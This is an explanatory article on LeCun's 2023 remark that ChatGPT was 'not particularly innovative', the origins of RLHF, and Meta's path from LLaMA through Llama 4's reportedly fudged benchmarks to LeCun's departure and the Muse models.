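# Yann LeCun's remark that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative", and Meta's turn to large language models

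## What LeCun said about ChatGPT in January 2023

In January 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the techniques underlying ChatGPT were "not particularly innovative" and that OpenAI, the company behind it, was not ahead of other laboratories. Within weeks Meta released its own language model, LLaMA. By 2026 Meta was spending well over $100 billion a year, much of it on AI, and LeCun had left to pursue a different approach.

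ChatGPT is a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). People use LLMs to write, answer questions and carry out tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Inside OpenAI*. LeCun made his remark less than two months later.

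LeCun had shared the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks that all current language models depend on. He was a professor at New York University, and in 2013 he had founded FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He knew the field's history first hand, and he worked for one of OpenAI's competitors.

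### The occasion and the claims

The fullest account is ZDNet's article of 23 January 2023, *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. LeCun had spoken on Zoom the week before to a small group of reporters and executives. He was a guest of the Collective[i] Forecast, a series of online talks from a company that sells AI software for sales teams. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* asked him whether the public would ever associate FAIR with breakthroughs the way it did OpenAI.

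In his answer, and elsewhere in a talk of an hour and a half, LeCun made five claims that are worth keeping apart, because different evidence bears on each:

- The techniques were not new. Many people had developed the parts of ChatGPT over many years, and "this did not come out of a vacuum".
- OpenAI was not ahead. Google and Meta had very similar technology, and so did "half a dozen startups".
- ChatGPT was good engineering. LeCun compared it with Watson, the IBM computer that competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and with the self-driving car that won Sebastian Thrun a US defence agency's desert race in 2005. Thrun's car had little new science in it either, he said; "it was just very well engineered".
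- Google and Meta had held back by choice, since both had "a lot to lose by putting out systems that make stuff up".
- Meta would produce such systems too. "Yeah, we're going to see this," he told Metz. He expected tools for making images as well as text, and had a use in mind: some 12 million shops advertise on Facebook, and most are too small to pay for a well-designed advertisement.

LeCun's remark about OpenAI's position appears in two wordings. ZDNet quotes him as calling OpenAI "not particularly an advance compared to the other labs, at all". NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary,'*, a short notice from LeCun's own engineering school, has "not particularly advanced" instead. The notice also runs two of his other sentences together, so it is the less careful copy. "Advanced" sounds more like a ranking of laboratories, but both wordings mean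 much the same because "compared to the other labs" immediately follows.

LeCun also thought that ChatGPT and similar systems lacked something essential, a complaint the headlines mostly left out. In remarks that appear in Digital Journal's *ChatGPT*, he called them "completely reactive" because they take in a few thousand words of context and generate the next token, without planning ahead or breaking a complex task into simpler ones. In his view, intelligent behaviour needs a world model, a system that learns to predict how a situation will change, including as a result of its own actions.

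### How OpenAI built ChatGPT

LeCun's remark was about the techniques behind ChatGPT. The four main ones are the transformer (a network design), pretraining, training on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and then repeatedly updates each list with information from other tokens. It does so through attention. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, which are themselves lists of numbers. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

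Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for a whole passage, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts scores into weights. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the network can learn to give "cat" a large weight when updating "it". Older recurrent networks worked through a text one position at a time, but a transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, which makes much better use of modern chips.

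Pretraining comes next and is the largest stage. The network predicts each next token in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the correct token more probable. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text. This is what LeCun means by self-supervised learning. OpenAI (2022) explained in its launch post that ChatGPT started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022.

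A pretrained model is good at continuing text, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI reused their method to train ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples and trained ChatGPT to imitate them.

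The last ingredient is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI picked messages at random from conversations between its trainers and the chatbot, sampled several alternatives to each from the model, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Then it trained the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that score highly, and repeated the process several times.

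The mathematics is short, and Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set it out for the simple case of two answers. Suppose that people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a prompt x. The reward model r learns by making this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, so the loss is close to zero when the preferred answer gets a much higher score and large when the scores are the wrong way round. The language model then learns to maximise

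R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. Without it, the model could stray into odd text unlike anything in the reward model's training, where the scores mean little.

### Where the parts came from

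LeCun's history of the transformer and of pretraining is sound. Vaswani and seven colleagues designed the transformer at Google. Other researchers already used attention mechanisms widely, nearly always with a recurrent network, and Vaswani's group removed the recurrence and relied on attention alone. LeCun credited Bengio with the first neural-network language model, about twenty years earlier, and noted that he had argued for self-supervised learning since before OpenAI existed. OpenAI did have a part in this history. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) credits several groups, from 2015 onwards, with establishing pretraining followed by further training, and its citations include a 2018 paper led by its OpenAI co-author Alec Radford.

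LeCun was less accurate about RLHF, at least as ZDNet reported him. The article paraphrases him as saying that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had pioneered the approach and OpenAI had not. The paper in question is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). In its experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the system trained on those predictions instead of a score that a programmer had written. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

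That was joint work between OpenAI and DeepMind. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) called it a collaboration and named three people from each laboratory. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) also credited DeepMind's safety team. The paper's first author, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014 by Akrour and others, and that their contribution was to make it work with deep learning on much harder tasks.

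The most important step towards ChatGPT was the move from robots and games to language, and OpenAI did much of the early work on it. Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT's model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on only 5,000 human comparisons, it produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well, because even after 60,000 comparisons the models mostly copied whole sentences, possibly because some judges treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

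A year later Stiennon and colleagues, again all at OpenAI, trained their labellers more closely and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only on examples, 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from length, as the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Researchers outside OpenAI were doing similar work. Both papers cite related studies on translation and dialogue, and Böhm and colleagues had applied a reward learned from human judgments to summaries in the same year as Ziegler's group.

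InstructGPT applied the method to requests of every kind. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The training sets contained about 13,000 prompts for the examples and 33,000 for the rankings. On prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had the same basic architecture but 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only what was in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI.

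OpenAI helped invent the modern form of RLHF, then did more than anyone else in these papers to make it work on language. The reported remark, or ZDNet's summary of it, is therefore wrong to suggest that OpenAI simply borrowed RLHF from DeepMind, and it makes OpenAI look more reliant on other people's work than it was. But this does not make ChatGPT itself novel. Ouyang and colleagues had published their method eight months before the launch, and OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection.

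LeCun was right on the narrow question of technique, and the people who built ChatGPT agreed. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them that March for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history in *MIT Technology Review*. Liam Fedus said the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that on standard benchmarks its raw abilities did not differ substantially from those of the earlier models. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. The four did have one reason to stress continuity, since it was also their explanation for releasing ChatGPT with little preparation beyond what they had done for earlier models. But they also had a clear commercial reason to claim a breakthrough, so their statements are strong evidence.

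The same interviews help to explain why so many users felt otherwise. Fedus said that the added conversational data had "a big positive impact". Schulman found the new model more accessible and better at inferring what a person wanted, and Leike called the improvement in its helpfulness "amazing progress". In the InstructGPT research, human feedback had made up for a hundredfold difference in model size. Familiar methods could therefore greatly change what people got from a model. That made ChatGPT important even if its underlying techniques were "not particularly innovative", and LeCun had limited his remark to those techniques.

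### The charge of sour grapes

The day after ZDNet's article appeared, Carpenter (2023) wrote in the *Fortune* piece *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* that the ZDNet headline read "like a classic case of Silicon Valley sour grapes". The suspicion had some basis, since Meta had released two language models in 2022 and both had gone badly. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released that summer, was by turns incoherent, offensive and prone to conspiracy theories.

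Galactica, an LLM for science, came out on 15 November, two weeks before ChatGPT. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised its ability to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online* and VentureBeat reported that Meta took the public demo down on 17 November after an outcry over output that sounded plausible but was false. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, described users mocking the papers Galactica made up. The code stayed available. The Conversation noted at the time that LeCun complained in public about the reaction.

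In January, LeCun was still defending Galactica on Twitter, in posts collected in The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. He blamed the outcry on "anti-Meta prejudice" and said that the Galactica team had withdrawn the demo without any intervention from management, to protect its members' mental health. He also said that Galactica produced less false information than ChatGPT, though The Decoder's account includes no test to support the comparison. If ChatGPT had since become the better of the two, LeCun argued, this was because OpenAI had spent two months gathering feedback from millions of users and paying cheap labour to label it. This explanation fits poorly with a low opinion of what OpenAI had done, because it credits human feedback for ChatGPT's public success where Galactica had failed.

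Galactica is a good reason to think that LeCun was annoyed, and perhaps to discount what he said about the relative quality of the two systems. It has no bearing on who invented the transformer, and many others agreed with him about that. Carpenter reported that AI researchers generally agreed with his fundamental points. Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?* acknowledged that he might come across as a researcher upset that his company was out of the limelight, but said he "actually makes a pretty good point".

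LeCun tried to narrow the dispute on 24 January, tweeting that he was criticising a perception among the public and the media that ChatGPT was a unique breakthrough "far ahead of everyone else", not OpenAI's work or its claims. Two days earlier he had been blunter about the technology, in a tweet that Digital Trends reproduced in *The AI expert at Meta has some harsh criticism of ChatGPT*. He wrote that LLMs still made things up, which was fine in a writing assistant but bad in a search engine, and that RLHF "merely mitigates the most frequent mistakes without actually fixing the problem".

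The better objection to the remark, in the same Digital Trends article, was that although OpenAI had not invented LLMs, giving the public such unrestricted access to one, long before Meta or Google would consider it, was surely innovative too. Carpenter argued similarly that if several companies have more or less the same technology, the one that turns it into something people enjoy using has achieved a good deal. LeCun had partly conceded this when he called ChatGPT "well put together", but he treated engineering as the lesser accomplishment. OpenAI's own staff had not foreseen how much the engineering would matter. Leike told Heaven in March that the team still did not know what was making ChatGPT so popular.

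## LLaMA and Meta's move into generative AI, 2022 to 2024

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023, a month after the press reported LeCun's remark, and set up a product group for generative AI three days later. Meta's researchers were working on LLaMA before ChatGPT came out, so the model did not come from a rush to copy ChatGPT after Meta's chief scientist had played it down. Meta's products fit that account of a reversal much better than LLaMA does.

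### The first LLaMA

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described four models with roughly 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They trained the two smaller ones on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, using only publicly available text. About two thirds of the text came from CommonCrawl, an archive of web pages, and another 15% from a second collection of web text. The rest was code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, and questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange.

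The main idea behind LLaMA was to train small models for longer than usual. Earlier research had worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters. Touvron and colleagues pointed out that this ignores the cost of running the model every time someone uses it. A larger model may be cheaper to train to a given quality, but a smaller one trained for longer will be cheaper to run. They found that their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter. The 65-billion-parameter model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter, close to the older recommendation.

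LLaMA was a transformer with three modifications, which the team credited to the earlier models GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the open-source GPT-Neo. LeCun's remark about ChatGPT's techniques therefore applied equally to LLaMA.

In the paper's main comparison, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. It won five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests on which both had scores, by margins of 0.3 percentage points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, to 17.6 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it scored 46.9% against GPT-3's 43.9%. This was impressive for a model that could run on a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. But GPT-3 dated from 2020, and ChatGPT ran on a later model, so the result did not show that LLaMA matched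 ChatGPT. The largest LLaMA scored 63.4% on MMLU, behind the 69.3% of Google's biggest PaLM model. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this was because they had trained on too few books and academic papers.

LLaMA was also not a chatbot. The four models had only been pretrained, without the later stages that produced ChatGPT. In a single experiment, the team briefly trained the largest model on instructions, which raised its MMLU score to 68.9%, but said that this was not the focus of its work. A Meta spokesperson told Wagner and Bass that none of the company's products used LLaMA (*Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race*, 2023).

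Meta (2023) announced that it would offer the models to researchers under a noncommercial licence and consider applications case by case. The reception of Galactica explains some of this caution. When someone asked why access was so limited, LeCun replied on X that the last time Meta had made an LLM available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". According to The New York Times (2023), Meta gave the model to 4,000 outside researchers, and within days someone had posted it on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then get LLaMA's weights, the trained parameters that are all a person needs to run the model. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, with little effect.

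### When the work began

Touvron and colleagues estimated that they had used 2,048 Nvidia A100 GPUs for about five months to develop the models. Five months of computing that ended at the release would have begun in late September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The estimate is rough, since the paper's figure for electricity use, 2,638 megawatt-hours, implies closer to four months of continuous running under its assumptions about power. Four months of computing would still have begun in late October, before ChatGPT's launch, and the start would be earlier if the computing ended before the release.

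Meta could have done all of LLaMA's final training after ChatGPT appeared, but the project was already under way by then. The final training runs took about 1.77 million GPU-hours, or 36 days on the full cluster, and LLaMA launched 86 days after ChatGPT. Reporting from inside the company also suggests that the project started earlier. McKay, in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, summarised an investigation by *The Information*, a technology news site. According to that summary, a FAIR team in Paris had started to develop a small, efficient model while a mostly American FAIR team was working on OPT-175B, a model as large as GPT-3 that Meta released in 2022. The two teams fought over computing power, and Meta eventually dropped OPT.

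Meta was also spending heavily on AI computing before ChatGPT, but mostly for other purposes. A Reuters investigation published in April 2023 reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spent five hours with his senior staff in late summer 2022 reviewing the company's computing capacity. On 20 September its new head of infrastructure, Santosh Janardhan, wrote in an internal memo that Meta had "a significant gap" in its tools for developing AI and needed "to invest heavily here". Until 2022 the company had run most of its AI on ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to it. Meta cancelled a large rollout of its own AI chip, ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs and began to redesign its data centres around them. The overhaul added about $4 billion a quarter to its capital spending.

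Meta wanted these chips mainly to improve its advertising and recommendations. TikTok was taking its users' attention, and Apple's new privacy rules had hurt its advertising business. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in February 2023 that "basically all of our AI capacity is going towards ads, feeds and Reels" (Meta's short videos). Four of Reuters' sources said that the company had not made generative AI products a priority until after ChatGPT. A Meta spokesperson replied that several teams had been building such products for more than a year, and confirmed that the work had since sped up. Both accounts can be true, since a company may have teams working on something it does not treat as urgent. Li's statement is the strongest evidence about priorities, because investors were excited about generative AI by then and she would have had good reason to mention a large effort if there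 had been one.

ChatGPT probably affected LLaMA's release more than its creation. The *New York Times* reported that the Paris researchers had nearly finished a model called Genesis, but that Meta's legal and policy staff objected to releasing it openly because they feared people would misuse it and blame Meta. Zuckerberg settled the matter in late January. He told executives that he would reorganise parts of the company, move hundreds of employees and hold weekly meetings on AI. Meta released Genesis as LLaMA a few weeks later.

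LeCun had a part in that decision, if the same article is right. He visited Meta's headquarters in California about six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, at most a week or two before he spoke to the reporters. In the lunch queue, he told Zuckerberg that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could do things for people on the internet. Otherwise, he warned, sites like Facebook and Instagram could die out. At dinner, Zuckerberg told him that he thought LeCun was right. The article relies on a single unnamed person for each half of the conversation, so it is not certain. If it happened, LeCun was privately urging Meta to catch up with OpenAI at about the time he was publicly denying that OpenAI was ahead. He could consistently have thought that OpenAI had a better product but no better science, but he did not put it that way to the reporters.

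### Products and money

Zuckerberg announced the GenAI group on 27 February. He wrote in a post that the group would "turbocharge" Meta's work and that the company was trying out chat in WhatsApp and Messenger and visual filters for Instagram (Barinka, 2023, *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*). The group brought together dozens of people from teams across Meta. Its head, Ahmad Al-Dahle, reported to the chief product officer, Chris Cox. FAIR had published research and left others to turn it into products, whereas Al-Dahle later described his task as developing state-of-the-art models and putting them "in product at record speed".

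That description comes from Goldman's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024), which covers the next two years in detail. Meta's leaders had not expected so many developers to want the leaked model, and they debated every week whether to release the next one openly. Some executives worried about legal liability and about how Meta could charge for a model it had given away. Zuckerberg decided in favour of an open release, and Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 for both research and commercial use. Meta called it open source, but "open weights" is more accurate, because people could download and adapt the model but Meta did not disclose its training data and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

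The day after Meta released Llama 2, Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told the BBC that LLMs were "in many ways" "quite stupid" and compared them to giant autofill tools, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*. LeCun's scepticism was not unusual at Meta, and it did not stop the company from investing in LLMs.

| Model | Release | Parameters (billions) | Developed by |
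|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | FAIR, in Paris |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | GenAI group |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8, 70 | GenAI group |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | GenAI group |

In September 2023, Meta introduced its first big generative AI products for consumers, an assistant called Meta AI and a set of chatbots with celebrity personas. By late 2024 the assistant was in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Meta was also using Llama to run tools that write text for advertisers. These tools were close to the help for small shops that LeCun had suggested in his talk.

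In January 2024 Zuckerberg went further, saying that the next generation of services "requires building full general intelligence", meaning AI with the whole range of human mental abilities. He moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the GenAI group, and LeCun and FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, began to report to Cox as well. Pursuing general intelligence was a large change in Meta's stated aims. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, recalled that Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, had dismissed artificial general intelligence as "technobabble". LeCun thought it was a long way off. Kahn saw the announcement largely as an appeal to researchers, whom OpenAI and other companies were hiring away. Zuckerberg similarly told *The Verge* that the best researchers wanted to work on ambitious problems. He also promised them that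 Meta's data centres would have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Meta's capital spending, which covers data centres, servers and other equipment, rose sharply before ChatGPT and fell in the year Meta turned to generative AI. In its annual results the company reported about $19 billion for 2021, $32 billion for 2022, $28 billion for 2023 and $39 billion for 2024, including payments on finance leases. One likely reason for the fall is that Meta had paused or cancelled data centres in four places while it redesigned them for GPUs. The purpose of the computing changed before spending rose again. Chip analysts estimated that Meta received 150,000 H100s in 2023, as many as Microsoft and three times as many as any other customer.

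Only part of Meta's $39 billion in capital spending in 2024 was for language models. Meta does not publish a figure for Llama alone, and in spring 2025 it told investors, in a passage quoted by SemiAnalysis, that most of its capital spending still supported the core business. The same GPUs can rank advertisements or train an LLM, so outsiders cannot separate the two precisely. The totals show how much Meta was prepared to spend on AI computing in general, but give only an upper limit on what it spent on LLMs.

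Many observers wondered why Meta would spend billions on models and then give them away. Zuckerberg answered in a July 2024 post, which Goldman describes, that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so free ones did not undercut its revenue as they would OpenAI's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Facebook had depended on Apple's and Google's app stores. By November 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 600 million times. Meta still relied partly on OpenAI, however, and Fortune (2024) reported that December that Metamate, an internal tool for Meta's staff, used GPT-4 alongside Llama because Llama alone could not answer every request well. Zuckerberg wanted Llama 4, due in 2025, to lead the field.

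### LeCun's part in Llama

People often treated Llama as LeCun's project, since he was Meta's best-known AI researcher. He denied this in a post on X on 27 November 2025, which Blockchain.News summarised in *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He said that he had not worked on any of the Llama models, and that his contribution had been to push for the open release of Llama 2. A team of about a dozen people at FAIR in Paris had made the first model, and the GenAI group had made Llama 2, 3 and 4. He also said that he had stopped leading FAIR in 2018 and had since worked on learning from video, world models and planning.

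LeCun has consistently described his role in Llama as minimal. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported him as saying he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM project since the original LLaMA. He discussed his role again on a podcast in May 2026, and the show notes for Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026) describe it as "zero technical influence on Llama". He made these statements when he was leaving Meta or had already left, after Llama 4 had disappointed, so he had a reason to distance himself from the project. But the earlier record supports him on the technical work. He is not among the LLaMA paper's 14 authors, and Kahn credited Llama 2 to the GenAI group in January 2024.

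LeCun's role in the open release is also well supported. Goldman reported in 2024, when Llama was a success, that he and Pineau had argued for it and that Zuckerberg had made the final decision. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun told the same story at a Paris technology conference in 2026 and named Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as his ally. In Heikkilä's interview, *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, he called Llama 2 a "watershed" that "changed the entire industry". He could be proud of it without changing his mind about LLMs, because he had argued for open release based on who should control the technology and how quickly outsiders could improve it.

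Some of LeCun's colleagues thought he had held back Meta's work on language models. In spring 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees, and *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?* summarised what they said. According to some of them, LLM researchers had struggled to get computing power and engineers because LeCun was unenthusiastic about the technology. Six of the 14 LLaMA authors had already left or lost their jobs. The critics were anonymous, and some may have been on the losing side of the fight between the Paris and American teams. Other causes included the GPU shortage and the embarrassment over Galactica. Pineau told *The Information* that leaders from across the company met about once a month to divide up computing power, so LeCun did not control it alone. But a chief scientist can affect what a company funds without writing any code, so his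 denials of technical influence do not answer the complaint.

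## Meta's superintelligence effort and LeCun's departure, 2025 to 2026

Zuckerberg had wanted Llama 4 to lead the field, but it came out in April 2025 to a poor reception. Meta responded by spending far more on language models and hiring new people to build them. By then LeCun was saying openly that LLMs could not get Meta to superintelligence, and he announced his departure later that year.

### Llama 4

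Abdullahi (2026) wrote in *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark' AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google* that developers were unimpressed by the Llama 4 models and that critics accused Meta of gaming its benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. LeCun later confirmed part of the accusation. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he told the *Financial Times* as he was leaving Meta that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different versions of the model for different tests to raise its scores.

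Readers assume that all the scores in a table come from one model. If a company tunes one version for conversation and another for mathematics, and reports the better score on each test, no single model that people can use achieves all the reported scores.

In April 2025 one of Meta's AI executives, who has since left, wrote on X that the claim that Meta had trained its models on test sets was "simply not true and we would never do that", according to Fortune (2026). Training on a test set means showing the model the test questions in advance, which is a worse form of cheating than choosing a favourable version of the model for each test. The executive's denial and LeCun's admission could both be true, because they concern different practices.

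LeCun had not worked on Llama 4 and was unhappy with the company when he gave the interview, so he was not an ideal source. But he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, and The Decoder noted that the use of different versions had become known almost immediately after the release. His account is probably right, though "a little bit" doesn't specify how much lower the scores would have been with a single model.

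LeCun also said Llama 4 was weak because Meta's product teams picked what was safe and proven, even though its researchers had plenty of new ideas. A company that does this falls behind, he said. In 2023, some of his colleagues had complained of nearly the opposite problem, that he lacked enthusiasm for language models.

### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" in Llama 4, and that he sidelined the whole GenAI group. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. Scale's 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta as chief AI officer.

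Wang took charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, and Zuckerberg said he aimed to deliver a "personal" version to everyone. Meta offered some researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million to join. LeCun was not convinced by these offers and said the future would tell whether they were a good idea.

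The reorganisation also put LeCun, the founder of FAIR, under Wang. LeCun said Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research", but acknowledged that he learned fast and knew what he did not know. LeCun said of reporting to Wang, "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do."

### LeCun's departure and AMI Labs

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after about 12 years. The main reason he gave was scientific. He described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", whereas he considered LLMs "a dead end when it comes to superintelligence". He suspected that many people at the company, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop saying so in public. "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong," he told the *Financial Times*. He also said that staying had become "politically difficult".

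LeCun's doubts about LLMs do not explain the timing of his departure very well, since he had held them since at least January 2023 and had stayed through Llama 2 and Llama 3. In that period FAIR could still pursue other approaches, and he had some say in how Meta released its models. In 2025 Meta staked its AI strategy on LLMs and had him report to Wang, who was responsible for that strategy. His remarks about Wang suggest that the new reporting line mattered to him as well as the change in strategy.

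His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. It was reportedly the largest first funding round for any European start-up. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes a Paris-based company with about a dozen staff and, as of early June, no product. LeCun is its executive chairman. He left the chief executive job to Alexandre LeBrun, who had worked under him at FAIR, because he considered himself "too disorganized for this, and also too old".

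AMI Labs is building world models, which learn, often from video, to predict how a situation will change instead of predicting the next token. The company is starting from the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA system converts the current scene and a later one into two lists of numbers that keep the main features of each, and it learns to predict the second list from the first. It does not try to predict every pixel of a video, since much of the detail is unpredictable. From video of a car on a tree-lined road, it could learn where the car is heading and ignore the movement of each leaf. A machine with a good world model could plan by predicting the results of several possible actions and choosing the best.

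The evidence for this approach is still mostly academic. In late May 2026 LeCun's research circle posted two preprints, one with a formal proof about what JEPA can learn and the other with a benchmark on which existing world models proved brittle. On 29 October LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in which they argued that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, treated this as possible proof that size does not determine a model's quality. The result would be striking for so small a model, but AMI Labs has to show that a better picture of the world leads to better planning and, eventually, to something people will buy. Around the turn of the year LeCun expected early "baby" versions of AMI Labs' systems within a year and full-scale ones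 a few years later.

### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called it a bellwether for Zuckerberg's multibillion-dollar push. Meta said in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that it had spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods and could now match the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing. It also admitted that Muse Spark had gaps in programming and long autonomous tasks.

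Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. It also kept the model's design and code private, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from the company's earlier strategy. LeCun had claimed credit only for the open release of Llama, and Meta abandoned that practice for its best model within months of his departure. However, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

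Muse Spark 1.1, an update in July, still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a public programming leaderboard. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. On 12 October it released Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full, which it had trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder Meta's "first frontier model", meaning one of the most advanced in the world.

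Meta published a comparison of Muse Wonder Full with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Riley (2026) gave the main results in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models*:

| Test | What the model has to do | Muse Wonder Full | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce legal work that meets every criterion | 13.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete very long programming tasks | 57.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 46.3% |
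| ProgramBench | Rebuild a complete program from scratch | 59% | Claude Opus 5.5: 70.5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Take a broad set of tests | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

Muse Wonder Full also led on DeepSWE 1.1, another test of long programming tasks. It scored below Claude Opus 5.5 on HealthBench Pro, which covers medicine, and on OSWorld V2.1, which covers computer use.

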